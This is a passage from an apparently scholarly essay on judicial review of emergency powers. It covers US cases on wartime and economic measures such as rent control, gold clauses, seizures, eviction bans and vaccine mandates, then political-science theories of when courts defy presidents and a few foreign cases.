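The comparison with a declaration of war is weaker than it seems, because Congress's vote creates the legal state of war, and a judge can confirm that the vote took place. A president who proclaims an invasion is making a factual claim that could be false. The Alien Enemies Act also requires both an invasion and a proclamation, so treating the proclamation as conclusive would make the word "invasion" redundant. In *Ludecke*, Congress had declared war and had not yet ended it.

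Story's argument about secrecy is a better reason for caution, but it is stronger in some cases than in others. Protests outside an immigration office are public, and police officers can testify about them. Immergut held a three-day trial in the Portland case. Intelligence about a hidden device in an inverter may be secret and highly technical, and demanding it in open court might help the saboteur. A judge could read it privately, as judges did in the Guantánamo cases, but she would learn less without the utility's engineers to point out mistakes.

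Speed matters as well. In the Illinois case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh feared that, under the majority's reading of the statute, the president could not use the Guard even if a mob were about to storm a courthouse in Philadelphia before regular troops could get there. He also warned that this reading may lead presidents to send the regular military instead. A supporter of *Martin v. Mott* would apply the first point to any judge who wants proof before the troops move, though speed matters much less after the first few days.

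The strongest reason for review is that officials sometimes give courts false information. They did so in *Korematsu* and again in the Portland case, where deferring judges had no reason to discover it. The remedies Story offered are also weaker than they were in 1827, because a second-term president will not face the voters again and Congress can seldom override his veto.

The honest-judgment test is a compromise that lets a judge demand some evidence without substituting her own estimate of the danger. Judges have ruled both for and against the government under it, so it does not guarantee that the government wins. Its main fault is that it extends deference to the president's view of the law as well as the facts. In *Newsom v. Trump*, one Ninth Circuit judge objected that the panel had let the president judge the legality of his own actions. A better version would defer to him about how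 many officers were injured and let the court decide what "rebellion" means.

Judges can already do much of this by accepting the president's facts and interpreting the statute, as the Fifth Circuit panel did. Eight of nine British law lords did something similar in a 2004 detention case, when they accepted that there was an emergency. How well this works depends on how Congress worded the statute.

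| Statute | Condition for using it | What a judge can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Alien Enemies Act | Declared war, or invasion or predatory incursion by a foreign nation or government | Define "invasion" and ask whether a gang counts as a government |
| National Guard statute | Invasion, rebellion, or inability to enforce the law with regular forces | Define "rebellion" and "regular forces" |
| IEEPA | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" mostly from abroad | Little with the threat itself, more with whether the measure deals with it |
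| National Emergencies Act | A "national emergency", which it does not define | Almost nothing |
| Insurrection Act | For one of its main powers, that the president "considers" it impracticable to enforce the law by ordinary means | Perhaps only ask whether he considered it in good faith |

A president who loses under a statute with a strict condition may therefore turn to one with a looser condition. The Supreme Court's order in the Illinois case did not limit the Insurrection Act, which would let him use regular troops as well as the Guard. The August 2026 grid order rests on IEEPA, so the utility would probably have a better chance arguing that IEEPA does not cover inverters the utility owns outright than arguing that no one could sabotage the grid.

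## Are economic emergency measures judged differently from wartime ones?

The government won most of the big economic cases in the first half of the twentieth century, some of them years after the fighting had stopped. It did so despite good reasons to expect judges to be bolder about rents and factories than about suspected enemy fighters. Judges deal with contracts and property every week, the facts are seldom secret, and a mistaken ruling usually costs money rather than lives. Vermeule himself limits his claim about unavoidable grey holes to national security.

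### Rents and mortgages

In October 1919, Congress declared that the war had caused a housing emergency in Washington, D.C. Its rent law let tenants stay after their leases ended if they kept paying rent, and created the rent commission whose powers the justices questioned in *Chastleton* in 1924. That December, a landlord named Hirsh told his tenant, Block, to leave the cellar and first floor of a building in the city when the lease ran out at the end of the month, but Block stayed.

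In *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), the Supreme Court upheld a rent-control law for Washington, D.C., by 5 to 4, more than two years after the Armistice. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that Congress's statement about the emergency deserved "great respect" but did not bind the courts. He accepted it because the housing shortage was common knowledge. He added that a time limit could justify a law that would be unconstitutional if it were permanent. Justice Joseph McKenna, dissenting, asked why public health depended on who rented a cellar for business, and feared that the ruling made way for socialism.

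Congress controlled rents again in the Second World War. A new act continued the controls in July 1947, and a day after it took effect a Cleveland landlord demanded rent increases of 40 and 60 percent. A trial judge sided with the landlord because President Truman had proclaimed the end of hostilities on the last day of 1946. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Woods v. Cloyd Miller Co* (1948). It held that Congress could use its war powers to address the housing shortage caused by the wartime lack of building materials and the return of large numbers of veterans.

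The justices recognized that a war affects an economy for years, and that their reasoning might let the war powers last as long. Their only answer was that courts could examine how Congress used those powers. Justice Jackson voted with the majority but called the war power the "most dangerous one to free government in the whole catalogue of powers".

The best-known sentence about economic emergencies comes from a case about a Minneapolis house. The Blaisdells lived in three of its 14 rooms and tried to rent out the others. When they fell behind on their mortgage, the lender foreclosed and bought the house in May 1932 for $3,700.98, the amount they owed, and they had a year to buy it back. In April 1933, Minnesota's legislature declared an economic emergency and let judges extend such deadlines to no later than May 1935. A judge gave the Blaisdells the full extension on condition that they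 pay the lender $40 a month, the house's rental value.

The Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". In *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Supreme Court nevertheless voted 5 to 4 to uphold a Minnesota law that let courts delay foreclosures during the Depression. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "emergency does not create power" but that it "may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power". He reasoned that every contract is subject to the state's continuing power to protect its people's vital interests. If a state could delay foreclosures after an earthquake, he argued, it could also do so in a depression.

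Justice George Sutherland argued in dissent that the framers wrote the contract clause because states were rescuing debtors in hard times, so hard times could not excuse breaking it. He was right about the history, which Hughes largely conceded. Hughes's distinction is also weaker than it sounds, because a lender can hardly tell a power that a state may use only in emergencies from one that the emergency created.

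Lenders' real protection came from the conditions Hughes attached. The emergency had to be real, the law had to serve the public rather than favored individuals, and the relief had to be reasonable and temporary. The Blaisdells' debt kept growing with interest, and after paying $40 a month for two years they would still have needed $4,258.82 to get the house back. Courts could also decide later that the emergency was over. The conditions had some force, because a few months afterwards the justices unanimously struck down an Arkansas law that shielded life insurance money from creditors with no limit on time or amount.

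### Poultry, gold and beef

Hughes used nearly the same words about emergencies in May 1935, when the Court ruled unanimously against the government. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 had declared a national emergency and let President Roosevelt approve "codes of fair competition", which industry groups usually drafted. A jury convicted the Schechter brothers, who ran kosher slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, of violating the poultry code, partly because they let customers choose individual birds.

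In *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court threw out the Schechters' convictions under the National Industrial Recovery Act. It held that Congress had given the president lawmaking power with almost no standards to guide him, and that the Schechters' local sales were beyond Congress's power over interstate commerce. "Extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power," Chief Justice Hughes wrote. The ruling ended codes covering more than 500 industries, although the act was due to expire three weeks later unless Congress renewed it. Congress restored the act's protection for unions that July in a more carefully written law, and set a national minimum wage in 1938.

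Three months before *Schechter*, the justices decided how much the government owed people who had lent it money. Many American bonds and contracts contained a gold clause, a promise to pay in gold dollars of a fixed weight, which protected lenders if the government reduced the dollar's gold value. In 1933, Roosevelt's administration took gold coins out of circulation, and Congress passed a resolution canceling gold clauses in private and government debts. In January 1934, Roosevelt cut the weight of the gold dollar from 25.8 grains to about 15.2, so anyone who could enforce a gold clause could demand $1.69 for every dollar of debt.

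The Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold the resolution for private debts. A railroad bondholder who wanted $38.10 for a $22.50 interest coupon got $22.50, because Congress's power over money overrode private contracts. Government bonds were harder because the government was canceling its own promise. John Perry owned a $10,000 bond from the First World War. He demanded $16,931.25, the Treasury offered him $10,000, and he sued.

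In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that the resolution was unconstitutional as applied to government bonds. Hughes reasoned that Congress may borrow "on the credit of the United States", and that this pledge would be worthless if a later Congress could cancel it. But Perry still had to prove he had lost money. If the Treasury had given him gold coins, he could not legally have exported them or sold them freely at home, so they would have been worth only $10,000 to him. He had not tried to show that $10,000 bought less than it had when he acquired the bond. (Prices were somewhat lower in 1934 than in 1918.) He therefore got no damages, and the court where he had sued could not award even a token sum.

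The weak point in this reasoning is that the government itself had made gold worth no more to Perry by restricting what he could do with it. Justice James McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, called the result "repudiation of national obligations". Eight of the nine justices thought the government had broken a binding promise, yet it paid nothing extra. About $12 billion of such bonds were outstanding, and paying $1.69 on the dollar would have cost roughly $8 billion more, when the whole federal debt was $28.5 billion.

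Roosevelt had prepared for defeat in the gold clause cases. On January 10, 1935, while lawyers were arguing them, he discussed the cases at the White House with Treasury officials, including the future Justice Jackson, according to The Jackson List's *White House Discussion of the Possibility of Losing in the Supreme Court* (2025). He wrote a speech, partly reprinted in Eric Rauchway's *Compelled to look beyond*, saying he was "compelled to look beyond the letter of the law to the spirit". He also apparently planned to suspend payment on the bonds for 90 days. Baude (2015) argues that Roosevelt's resistance would mostly have been constitutional, because the government can refuse to let people sue it, but finds no obvious legal basis for the suspension. In August 1935, Congress withdrew permission to sue the government over gold clauses.

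*Perry* is an odd case under the four tests of a meaningful check. The Court reached the merits during the Depression and ruled against the government on the main legal question, but the government still did what it had intended. Lawyers have since cited the ruling in disputes over the federal debt limit, so the principle may help future bondholders more than it helped Perry.

During the Second World War, Congress made it harder to raise legal objections to economic controls. The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 let an administrator set maximum prices. A seller who thought a price unlawful had 60 days to protest to the administrator, and could then go only to a special Emergency Court of Appeals, which had no power to suspend the price while it considered the case. Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer, sold beef above the maximum without protesting first. When the government prosecuted him,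 the trial judge would not let him argue that the price was invalid.

The Supreme Court upheld Yakus's conviction by 6 to 3 in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). The majority thought that he had a fair chance to object, and that the act gave the administrator enough guidance, unlike the law in *Schechter*. Justice Wiley Rutledge objected that Congress should not be able to make a court convict someone while forbidding it to consider whether the rule he broke was lawful. The same day, in *Bowles v. Willingham*, the Court held that the government could limit a landlord's rents before giving her a hearing, as long as she could get review afterwards.

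The war alone may not explain why the Court deferred more in the beef case than in the Depression-era poultry case, because the Court's membership had also changed. By 1944, Roosevelt had appointed seven of the nine justices and promoted another to chief justice.

### Stopping a seizure and paying for one

The government took over many businesses during the Second World War, often because a strike threatened production or an employer refused to accept a War Labor Board ruling. Montgomery Ward, a large retail and mail-order chain, refused to sign the union contract the board had ordered. In April 1944, the government seized its Chicago property, and soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The government soon returned the property but seized company facilities in several cities that December.

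A 1943 statute let the president seize any plant, mine or facility equipped to manufacture, mine or produce goods needed for the war. In January 1945, a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally seized Montgomery Ward's shops and warehouses because they did not produce anything. The army stayed while the government appealed, and in June an appeals court reversed the ruling by 2 to 1. The army returned the property in October, and the Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot. The judge's ruling had stood for four months without getting the company its buildings back.

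Pewee Coal, a mining company, asked for money instead. On May 1, 1943, the government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. It flew the American flag over them, put up signs reading "United States Property!" and made the mines' managers act as its agents. Pewee's mine lost $36,128.96 under government control, which lasted until October.

In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government had taken the mine, so the Fifth Amendment required it to pay "just compensation". They split 5 to 4 over the amount, upholding a lower court's award of $2,241.26, mainly for higher wages that the government had ordered. Four justices thought that whoever runs a business should bear all its losses, but Pewee had not appealed for the rest. Justice Stanley Reed, who cast the deciding vote, would have made the government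 pay only for the losses it caused. He reasoned that otherwise, running a failing railroad for a few months might oblige the government to bail it out. Eight years after the seizure, Pewee recovered about 6 percent of its losses.

Pewee's claim was different in kind from the one the steel companies brought a year later in *Youngstown*.

| | Stopping a seizure | Getting paid for one |
|---|---|---|
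| What the owner argues | The president had no power to take the property | The government took the property for public use and owes its value |
| What the owner gets | The property back | Money, often years later |
| What the government keeps | Nothing | Control for as long as it wants, at a price |
| Example | Steel mills, 1952 | Pewee's mine, 1951 |

An owner who asks for compensation accepts that the government may keep the property, because the Fifth Amendment allows takings within limits. Money also can't undo every effect of a seizure. It would not restore Avery's policy toward unions, for instance. An owner may not be able to get compensation later, either. In the steel case, Justice Black noted that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether an owner could recover money for an illegal seizure. If those doubts are right, owners whose property is seized illegally have the greatest need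 for an injunction.

Having to pay compensation still restrains officials, because they need the money from Congress and may be more careful about what they take. But whether owners are compensated depends heavily on the form of the measure. In 1923, the Supreme Court held that the government owed the full market price for coal it had requisitioned under a First World War statute. In 1942, the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that their equipment and workers could serve the war effort. The Board never took possession of the mines, and in 1958 the Court ruled that the owners were due nothing.

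The utility with the Chinese-made inverters could face the same problem. If the Secretary of Energy took the inverters for government use, the utility would have a strong claim to their market price. If he only ordered it to disconnect them, his lawyers would cite the gold mine case and the utility might get nothing, so it would have more reason to ask a judge to stop the order before it took effect.

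### Evictions, vaccines and student loans

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Congress banned evictions for 120 days from many rental properties with federal support. In September, after that ban had lapsed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a broader one, arguing that evicted tenants would spread the virus by moving into crowded homes. The agency relied on a 1944 statute that lets officials make the rules they judge necessary to stop disease from crossing state lines. The statute lists examples such as fumigation and the destruction of infected animals.

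Landlords and their trade associations sued to end the CDC's pandemic ban on evictions. In May 2021, Judge Dabney Friedrich of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them but suspended her ruling during the appeal. In June, the Supreme Court refused, 5 to 4, to lift the suspension. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, agreed with the landlords that the CDC had exceeded its power, but he left the ban in place because it would expire in a month and the government needed time to hand out rental aid. He wrote that any further extension would need a new law from Congress.

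Congress did not pass one. The ban expired on July 31, and three days later the CDC issued another, covering counties where the virus was spreading quickly. President Biden admitted that most constitutional scholars thought the new ban would probably fail, but said that litigation would give officials more time to distribute the aid. On August 13, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia left the new ban in place because an earlier appeals court decision bound the judge.

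In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the CDC's second eviction ban on August 26 by a vote of 6 to 3, without hearing oral argument. The majority thought that a power to fumigate buildings did not include a power over landlords across at least 80 percent of the country. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent stressed that infections were surging, which the majority did not dispute. The second ban had lasted only 23 days, but the CDC's bans had by then lasted nearly a year.

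The vaccine cases come closest to a controlled experiment, because the Supreme Court decided two of them on the same day in January 2022, when US infections were near their peak. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had ordered employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated or tested weekly, a rule that covered about 84 million people. The federal health department had ordered hospitals and other providers that take Medicare or Medicaid money to vaccinate their staff, about 10 million people.

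The Court blocked OSHA's rule for employers by 6 to 3 in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. The majority said that Congress had let OSHA regulate workplace dangers, and that COVID-19 was a danger people also faced at home and at ball games. The dissenters answered that people catch the virus at work too, and that the statute covers "new hazards". The Court allowed the hospital rule by 5 to 4 in *Biden v. Missouri*. The statutes in that case let the health secretary set conditions for patients' health and safety, and secretaries had long required hospitals to control infections. OSHA withdrew its rule within two weeks, while the hospital rule lasted until 2023.

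The 2022 student loan plan relied on emergency powers. A 2003 act lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student aid rules to help people affected by a war or national emergency. The Trump and Biden administrations used the act to extend a pause on loan payments. The Biden administration then announced that it would cancel up to $10,000 per borrower, or $20,000 for those who had received grants for low-income students. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that canceling about $430 billion of debt went far beyond modifying the rules.

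By then an appeals court had blocked the plan for more than seven months, so it had not canceled anyone's debt. The COVID-19 emergency had also ended. The administration turned to other loan programs and canceled more than $180 billion in debt through them by January 2025, though courts blocked some of those efforts too.

### Does the kind of emergency explain the results?

| Case | Who had approved the measure | What happened to it |
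|---|---|---|
| *Block v. Hirsh* (1921) | Congress, in a law on Washington rents | Stayed in force |
| *Blaisdell* (1934) | Minnesota's legislature, in a law on foreclosures | Stayed in force |
| *Perry* (1935) | Congress, in a resolution on gold clauses | Unconstitutional, but the government paid nothing |
| *Schechter* (1935) | Congress, but it left nearly all the content to the president and industry | Ended |
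| *Yakus* (1944) | Congress, in a law on price controls | Stayed in force |
| *Woods v. Miller* (1948) | Congress, in a law on rents | Stayed in force |
| *Alabama Realtors* (2021) | The CDC, under a general law of 1944 | Ended |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | OSHA, under a general law of 1970 | Ended |
| *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) | The health department, under laws on Medicare and Medicaid | Stayed in force |
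| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | The Education Department, under an emergency law of 2003 | Never began |

These cases do not support the idea that the government loses more often over economic measures. With the steel seizure, the Iranian assets case and the tariffs included, the government lost six of 13 economic cases, against six of the nine military cases compared earlier, from *Milligan* to *Boumediene*. Both sets consist of famous cases, so neither gives a true rate. Some cases also belong to both categories, since rent control in 1948 rested on the war power and the steel mills were making material for an army in Korea.

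The six economic defeats came sooner, a median of about 11 months from the start of the measure to the Supreme Court's ruling, compared with about 33 for the military defeats. They also changed more, because evictions could resume at once and Truman handed back the mills, while the government kept prisoners at Guantánamo for years after *Boumediene*. This is likely because trade associations, steel companies and states had lawyers ready and losses they could prove, while Yaser Hamdi spent two years in a brig without being able to see a lawyer. Judges in the economic cases also did not have to worry about freeing a terrorist.

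Who wins seems to depend more on the statute than on whether the emergency is economic or wartime. In five of the 13 cases, a legislature had approved the particular kind of measure, and the government was able to keep it every time. In the other eight, the executive relied on general words or no statute, and it lost six. It won on the hospital rule and on the suspension of lawsuits against Iran in *Dames & Moore*. Congress had plainly meant to approve codes like the one in *Schechter*, but the justices held that it had approved almost anything, which left them no limits to enforce.

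Timing could also explain this, since all five of those victories date from before 1950 and most of the defeats are recent. After 1937, the Court stopped protecting property and contracts from most economic laws and began upholding any that had a rational basis. Posner and Vermeule want courts to apply that test in emergencies, and businesses now face it even in normal times. A company is therefore unlikely to show that an economic measure violates its rights, so it will usually argue that Congress never authorized the measure. Recent justices have also demanded clearer authorization, which makes that argument easier to win.

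The vaccine rulings avoid the problem of comparing periods, but the votes offer less support for the view that a statute's wording settles such cases. Three justices would have allowed both rules and four would have blocked both. The other two, Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, thought one was lawful and the other was not. The wording decided which rule survived only because they were open to either answer.

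As Issacharoff and Pildes argued, wartime cases, like economic ones, mostly depend on whether Congress authorized the president's action. The two differ when Congress and the president agree and the challenger claims that both have violated the Constitution. In *Boumediene*, foreign prisoners won hearings on such a claim during a war. In *Perry*, an economic case, an American bondholder persuaded the Court that Congress had acted unconstitutionally but received only the $10,000 the Treasury had already offered him.

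## What political conditions lead courts to defy a president?

When the justices decided *Perry* in 1935, President Roosevelt had large majorities in both houses of Congress, and the Court had no way to make the Treasury pay bondholders in gold. Either fact could have made the justices cautious, and political scientists have developed a theory around each. In the regime politics theory, courts mostly act in line with the governing coalition, the alliance that controls national politics, and defy leaders whose coalition is weak or divided. In the strategic account, judges weigh the risk of being ignored or punished before ruling against an executive.

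### Courts as part of the governing coalition

Political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 article *Decision-Making in a Democracy* asked whether the Supreme Court protects minorities from majorities. The Court had struck down federal laws in 78 cases, about half of them more than four years after Congress passed the law, when the politicians behind it might have lost power. Of the 38 cases decided within four years, 23 involved major policies. In 17 of those, Congress eventually got the policy it wanted, though a ban on child labor took 25 years.

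Dahl attributed the Court's usual agreement with the president and Congress to appointments. A new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so its views were "never for long out of line" with theirs. He expected the Court to defeat only a weak majority, such as one that was breaking up or didn't care much about the policy.

Graber (1993), in *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty*, added that politicians often want judges to step in. Party leaders avoid issues that divide their own supporters, as slavery and abortion did, and may quietly encourage the courts to settle them. Whittington (2005), in *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, gives an example from 1996. President Clinton wanted a telecommunications bill, and the Senate attached a ban on indecent material online that his Justice Department considered unconstitutional. He signed the bill and his lawyers defended the ban, but the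 Supreme Court struck it down the next year, which suited him.

Nearly all this evidence concerns statutes, and a president may issue an emergency order without the support of a majority in Congress. Dahl thought the Court was most effective at setting limits for officials and agencies, so his theory does not predict that presidents acting alone will usually win.

### The risk of being ignored

In *The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker*, Epstein, Knight and Martin (2001) build on Dahl but assume that justices think ahead. On this view, a justice who wants a ruling to last has to consider whether Congress will reverse it or the president will refuse to carry it out.

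The classic example is *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). *On the Struggle for Judicial Supremacy* uses game theory to analyze the conflict it was part of. William Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order President Jefferson's administration to deliver his commission as a justice of the peace. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Marbury had a right to the commission, but that the Court could not issue the order because the statute letting it do so was unconstitutional. Marshall claimed the power to strike down laws without giving Jefferson an order he could disobey.

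Officials can also evade a ruling without openly refusing to obey it. In *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*, Vanberg describes how Bavaria responded when Germany's constitutional court struck down its rule requiring a crucifix in every elementary classroom in 1995. The state passed a new law that kept the crucifixes and told principals to seek a compromise if parents objected. In the decade after *INS v. Chadha* held legislative vetoes unconstitutional, the US Congress put more than 200 new ones into statutes. Vanberg finds that public opinion and the transparency of politics influence judges' decisions. Officials have more to fear from evading a ruling if voters support the court and can see the evasion.

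Judges who can lose their jobs have another reason to be careful. In *The Logic of Strategic Defection*, Helmke (2002) studied 7,562 votes by Argentine Supreme Court justices between 1976 and 1995, when new governments routinely replaced the justices they inherited. The justices ruled against the government more often near the end of weak governments, whether military or elected. Helmke argues that they were trying to please the next government. American justices have much less to fear because they serve for life and Congress has never removed one.

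### An order ignored and a threat believed

John Merryman's case shows that a court that defies a president risks being ignored. When soldiers arrested Merryman in May 1861, Chief Justice Taney ordered the general in command to bring him to court. The general refused, and guards at the fort turned away the marshal who came to arrest the general for contempt. In his opinion, Taney admitted that he had met "a force too strong for me to overcome". Lincoln answered in a message to Congress that July, asking whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted to save that one. In 1863 Congress passed an act that let the president suspend habeas corpus.

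Regime politics explains Taney's ruling against Lincoln fairly well. Andrew Jackson, a Democrat, had appointed Taney in the 1830s, and Taney had written the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which Lincoln's new Republican coalition campaigned against. The strategic account explains the ruling less well, because Taney could see that the army would not obey, though a defender could say that he was writing for the public. The full Supreme Court avoided a confrontation in *Vallandigham* in 1864, but either account can explain that, because Lincoln had by then appointed four of its ten justices.

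In *Ex parte Quirin* (1942), the justices had reason to think that President Roosevelt would ignore a ruling against him. Eight German saboteurs had landed by submarine in New York and Florida, and Roosevelt set up a military commission to try them. Attorney General Francis Biddle recalled in his memoirs that Roosevelt said he would not hand the men over to a marshal with a writ of habeas corpus. Justice Owen Roberts reportedly warned his colleagues privately that Roosevelt might have the men shot whatever the Court did, and Chief Justice Stone replied that this would be dreadful.

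The Court heard argument on July 29 and 30 and upheld the commission on July 31 in a brief order without full reasons. The government executed six of the men on August 8, and the Court published its opinion on October 29. Stone had found it hard to write, partly because the commission's procedures may have broken rules that Congress had set. If the Court had found by then that they did, it would have been admitting that it had let six men die after an unlawful trial.

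The reported threat probably influenced how the justices handled the case, but it may not have changed the result. Roosevelt had appointed seven of the nine justices, his approval was above 70 percent, and his party controlled Congress. The justices also had a legal reason to uphold the trial, since Congress had authorized such commissions. Regime politics, the strategic account and the law could each explain the ruling.

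### Three presidents who lost

The table gives the political situation when Presidents Truman, Bush and Trump lost. Approval figures are rounded from national polls.

| Ruling | Approval | Who controlled Congress | Which party's presidents had appointed the justices | Vote against the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Youngstown*, June 1952 | About 30% | Democrats, his party | 9 Democratic | 6–3 |
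| *Rasul* and *Hamdi*, June 2004 | Just under 50% | Republicans, his party | 7 Republican, 2 Democratic | 6–3 in *Rasul*; 8–1 on Hamdi's right to more process |
| *Hamdan*, June 2006 | High 30s | Republicans, his party | 7 Republican, 2 Democratic | 5–3 |
| *Boumediene*, June 2008 | About 30% | Democrats | 7 Republican, 2 Democratic | 5–4 |
| *Learning Resources*, February 2026 | About 40% | Republicans, his party | 6 Republican, 3 Democratic | 6–3 |

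In each case, presidents of the defeated president's party had appointed most of the justices, so simple party loyalty explains none of these defeats. Regime politics theory can explain them only through divisions within the party, which are easy to find for Truman and Trump. Truman had already announced that he would not run again, and Congress had passed the Taft–Hartley Act over his veto with many Democratic votes. A few Republican senators had voted with Democrats in October 2025 for resolutions against Trump's tariffs, and the US Chamber of Commerce, usually a Republican ally, opposed the tariffs in court.

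*Boumediene* closely fits Dahl's theory. The Court struck down an act only 20 months old, but the Republicans who had passed it lost control of Congress a month after Bush signed it.

*Rasul* and *Hamdi* are harder to explain this way. Bush had fairly good approval ratings, his party held both houses, and he won re-election in November 2004. He had appointed none of the justices, but that does not explain why six of the seven Republican appointees rejected his position in *Hamdi*. The strategic account fits somewhat better, because *Hamdi* required only a hearing, which the government could have given without releasing anyone.

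Unpopular presidents sometimes win in court, so a list of defeats can't show that unpopularity causes them. In June 2018, President Trump won the travel ban case, *Trump v. Hawaii*, with approval in the low 40s, a Republican Congress and five Republican appointees on the Court. His political position was much the same when he lost the tariff case in 2026. The statutes seem to explain the different outcomes, because immigration law explicitly lets a president bar foreigners from entering, while IEEPA does not mention tariffs.

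*Armed Conflict, Presidential Power, and the Supreme Court* (Curry 2015), a conference paper, covers 399 votes in 45 cases about presidential power between 1949 and 2007, including cases that presidents won. Ideology was the only consistent predictor. The further a justice's politics were from the president's, the less likely the justice was to support him. Presidents did better in peacetime domestic cases when their approval had risen over the previous three months, but popularity had no statistically significant effect in foreign policy cases.

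These results favor regime politics over the idea that justices follow the polls. But the nine votes in a case are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of votes, and many of the cases involved no emergency. Curry also measured changes in approval, not its level, so the measure would not distinguish a president stuck at 30 percent from one steady at 70 percent.

### One new justice

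In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, California limited religious services to 25 percent of a building's capacity, with a maximum of 100 people. A church near San Diego asked the Supreme Court to block the limit, and the justices refused, 5 to 4, in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that California treated concerts and lectures at least as strictly, and that judges should give elected officials wide latitude when the science is uncertain.

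Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with Roberts, died in September, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her in October. New York had limited services to ten people in its worst-hit zones and 25 in the next worst, but set no such limit on grocery stores and other businesses it called essential. On November 25, the Court blocked New York's limits, 5 to 4, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. The eight justices other than Barrett each took the same side, state or church, as they had in May.

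Reported infections in the United States were several times higher in November than in May, so the idea that judges grow bolder as an emergency fades predicts the wrong result. Changes in public support for the Court or in the risk that officials would evade its rulings do not obviously explain the result either.

But the two cases differed in more than the justices. New York's limits were stricter than California's, and even Roberts thought they might be unconstitutional. He voted against blocking them because the governor had already eased the limits on the churches and synagogues that sued. Two other rulings help to separate the new justice from the new rules:

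- In July 2020, with Ginsburg still on the Court, the justices voted 5 to 4 to leave in place a Nevada rule that limited churches to 50 people while casinos could fill half their capacity. That rule was arguably as lopsided as New York's, so Barrett's arrival probably did change the outcome in November.
- In February 2021, with Barrett on the Court, the justices blocked California's ban on indoor services but let it keep a 25 percent limit. The content of the rule therefore still mattered.

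The officials who lost the worship cases were Democratic governors, not a president. President Trump had urged governors in May to let churches reopen, so the rulings fit a pattern Whittington describes, in which justices help national leaders against states that resist them. He counts more than 1,100 cases in which the Court struck down state or local policies, compared with just over 150 for federal ones. The worship cases are good evidence that appointments affect emergency rulings, but weaker evidence about whether Barrett would defy the president who had appointed her. She did defy him five years later, in the tariff case.

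### Where the explanations part ways

The two accounts make the same prediction in two of the four situations below.

| | The public would punish the president for ignoring the Court | The public would let him ignore the Court |
|---|---|---|
| **The governing coalition, including most justices, supports him** | Regime politics: he wins. Strategic account: he can lose. | Both: he wins. |
| **The coalition is divided, or most justices come from a rival one** | Both: he can lose. | Regime politics: he can lose. Strategic account: he wins, or the judges avoid the question. |

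*Quirin* belongs in the top right box. *Youngstown* and the tariff case, the most famous presidential defeats, belong in the bottom left, so they do little to show which account is right. *Merryman* seems to belong in the bottom right, which supports the regime politics account, though it was the act of a single judge. *Hamdi* may belong in the top left, which would support the strategic account.

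These placements are debatable, because nearly every American party is divided over something. A scholar can attribute Truman's loss to the quarrels among Democrats, but could have attributed a win to the fact that Democrats had appointed all nine justices. The strategic account is just as flexible if scholars take a bold ruling as proof that judges felt safe and a cautious one as proof that they were afraid. Helmke is more careful, because she says her theory would be wrong if judges in danger of removal stayed loyal to an outgoing government or opposed it only in minor cases.

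A fair test of the American cases would measure the coalition's unity and public opinion before each ruling, and include the cases that presidents won. Votes in Congress and briefs from members of the president's party could show how divided the coalition was. Polls could measure whether voters would accept a president who disobeyed the Court. Researchers could then test the strategic account by following the same justices as those measures changed, and the regime politics account by comparing rulings just before and after an unexpected vacancy.

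Whether judges defy a president may also depend on who has to act after the ruling. If judges fear being ignored, they should be bolder when they need only refuse to enforce a fine than when they must order an army to release a prisoner. The justices' private papers can show whether they discussed this risk, as they apparently did in *Quirin*, but justices often keep them closed for decades.

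## How have high courts in other countries dealt with emergency powers?

American judges seldom decide whether an emergency is real, and they cannot rule until someone with an injury sues. Judges in other countries work under different rules, so their record helps show which habits of American judges come from the pressure of a crisis and which come from American law. Like *Korematsu* and *Youngstown*, the best-known foreign cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often governments win.

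### Three courts that stood aside

In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (November 1941), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled 4 to 1 that the Home Secretary could decide for himself whether he had reasonable cause to detain someone. In May 1940, Home Secretary Sir John Anderson had ordered the detention of Robert Liversidge, a businessman serving in the Royal Air Force. The wartime regulation had originally let the Home Secretary detain people if he was "satisfied" that they were dangerous, but after members of Parliament objected, ministers changed the wording to "reasonable cause to believe". The ruling in effect gave him back the discretion that Parliament had taken away. Liversidge could still go to an advisory committee, but the Home Secretary could reject its advice. British judges later abandoned the ruling, and in 1980 Lord Diplock called the majority "expediently and, at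 that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

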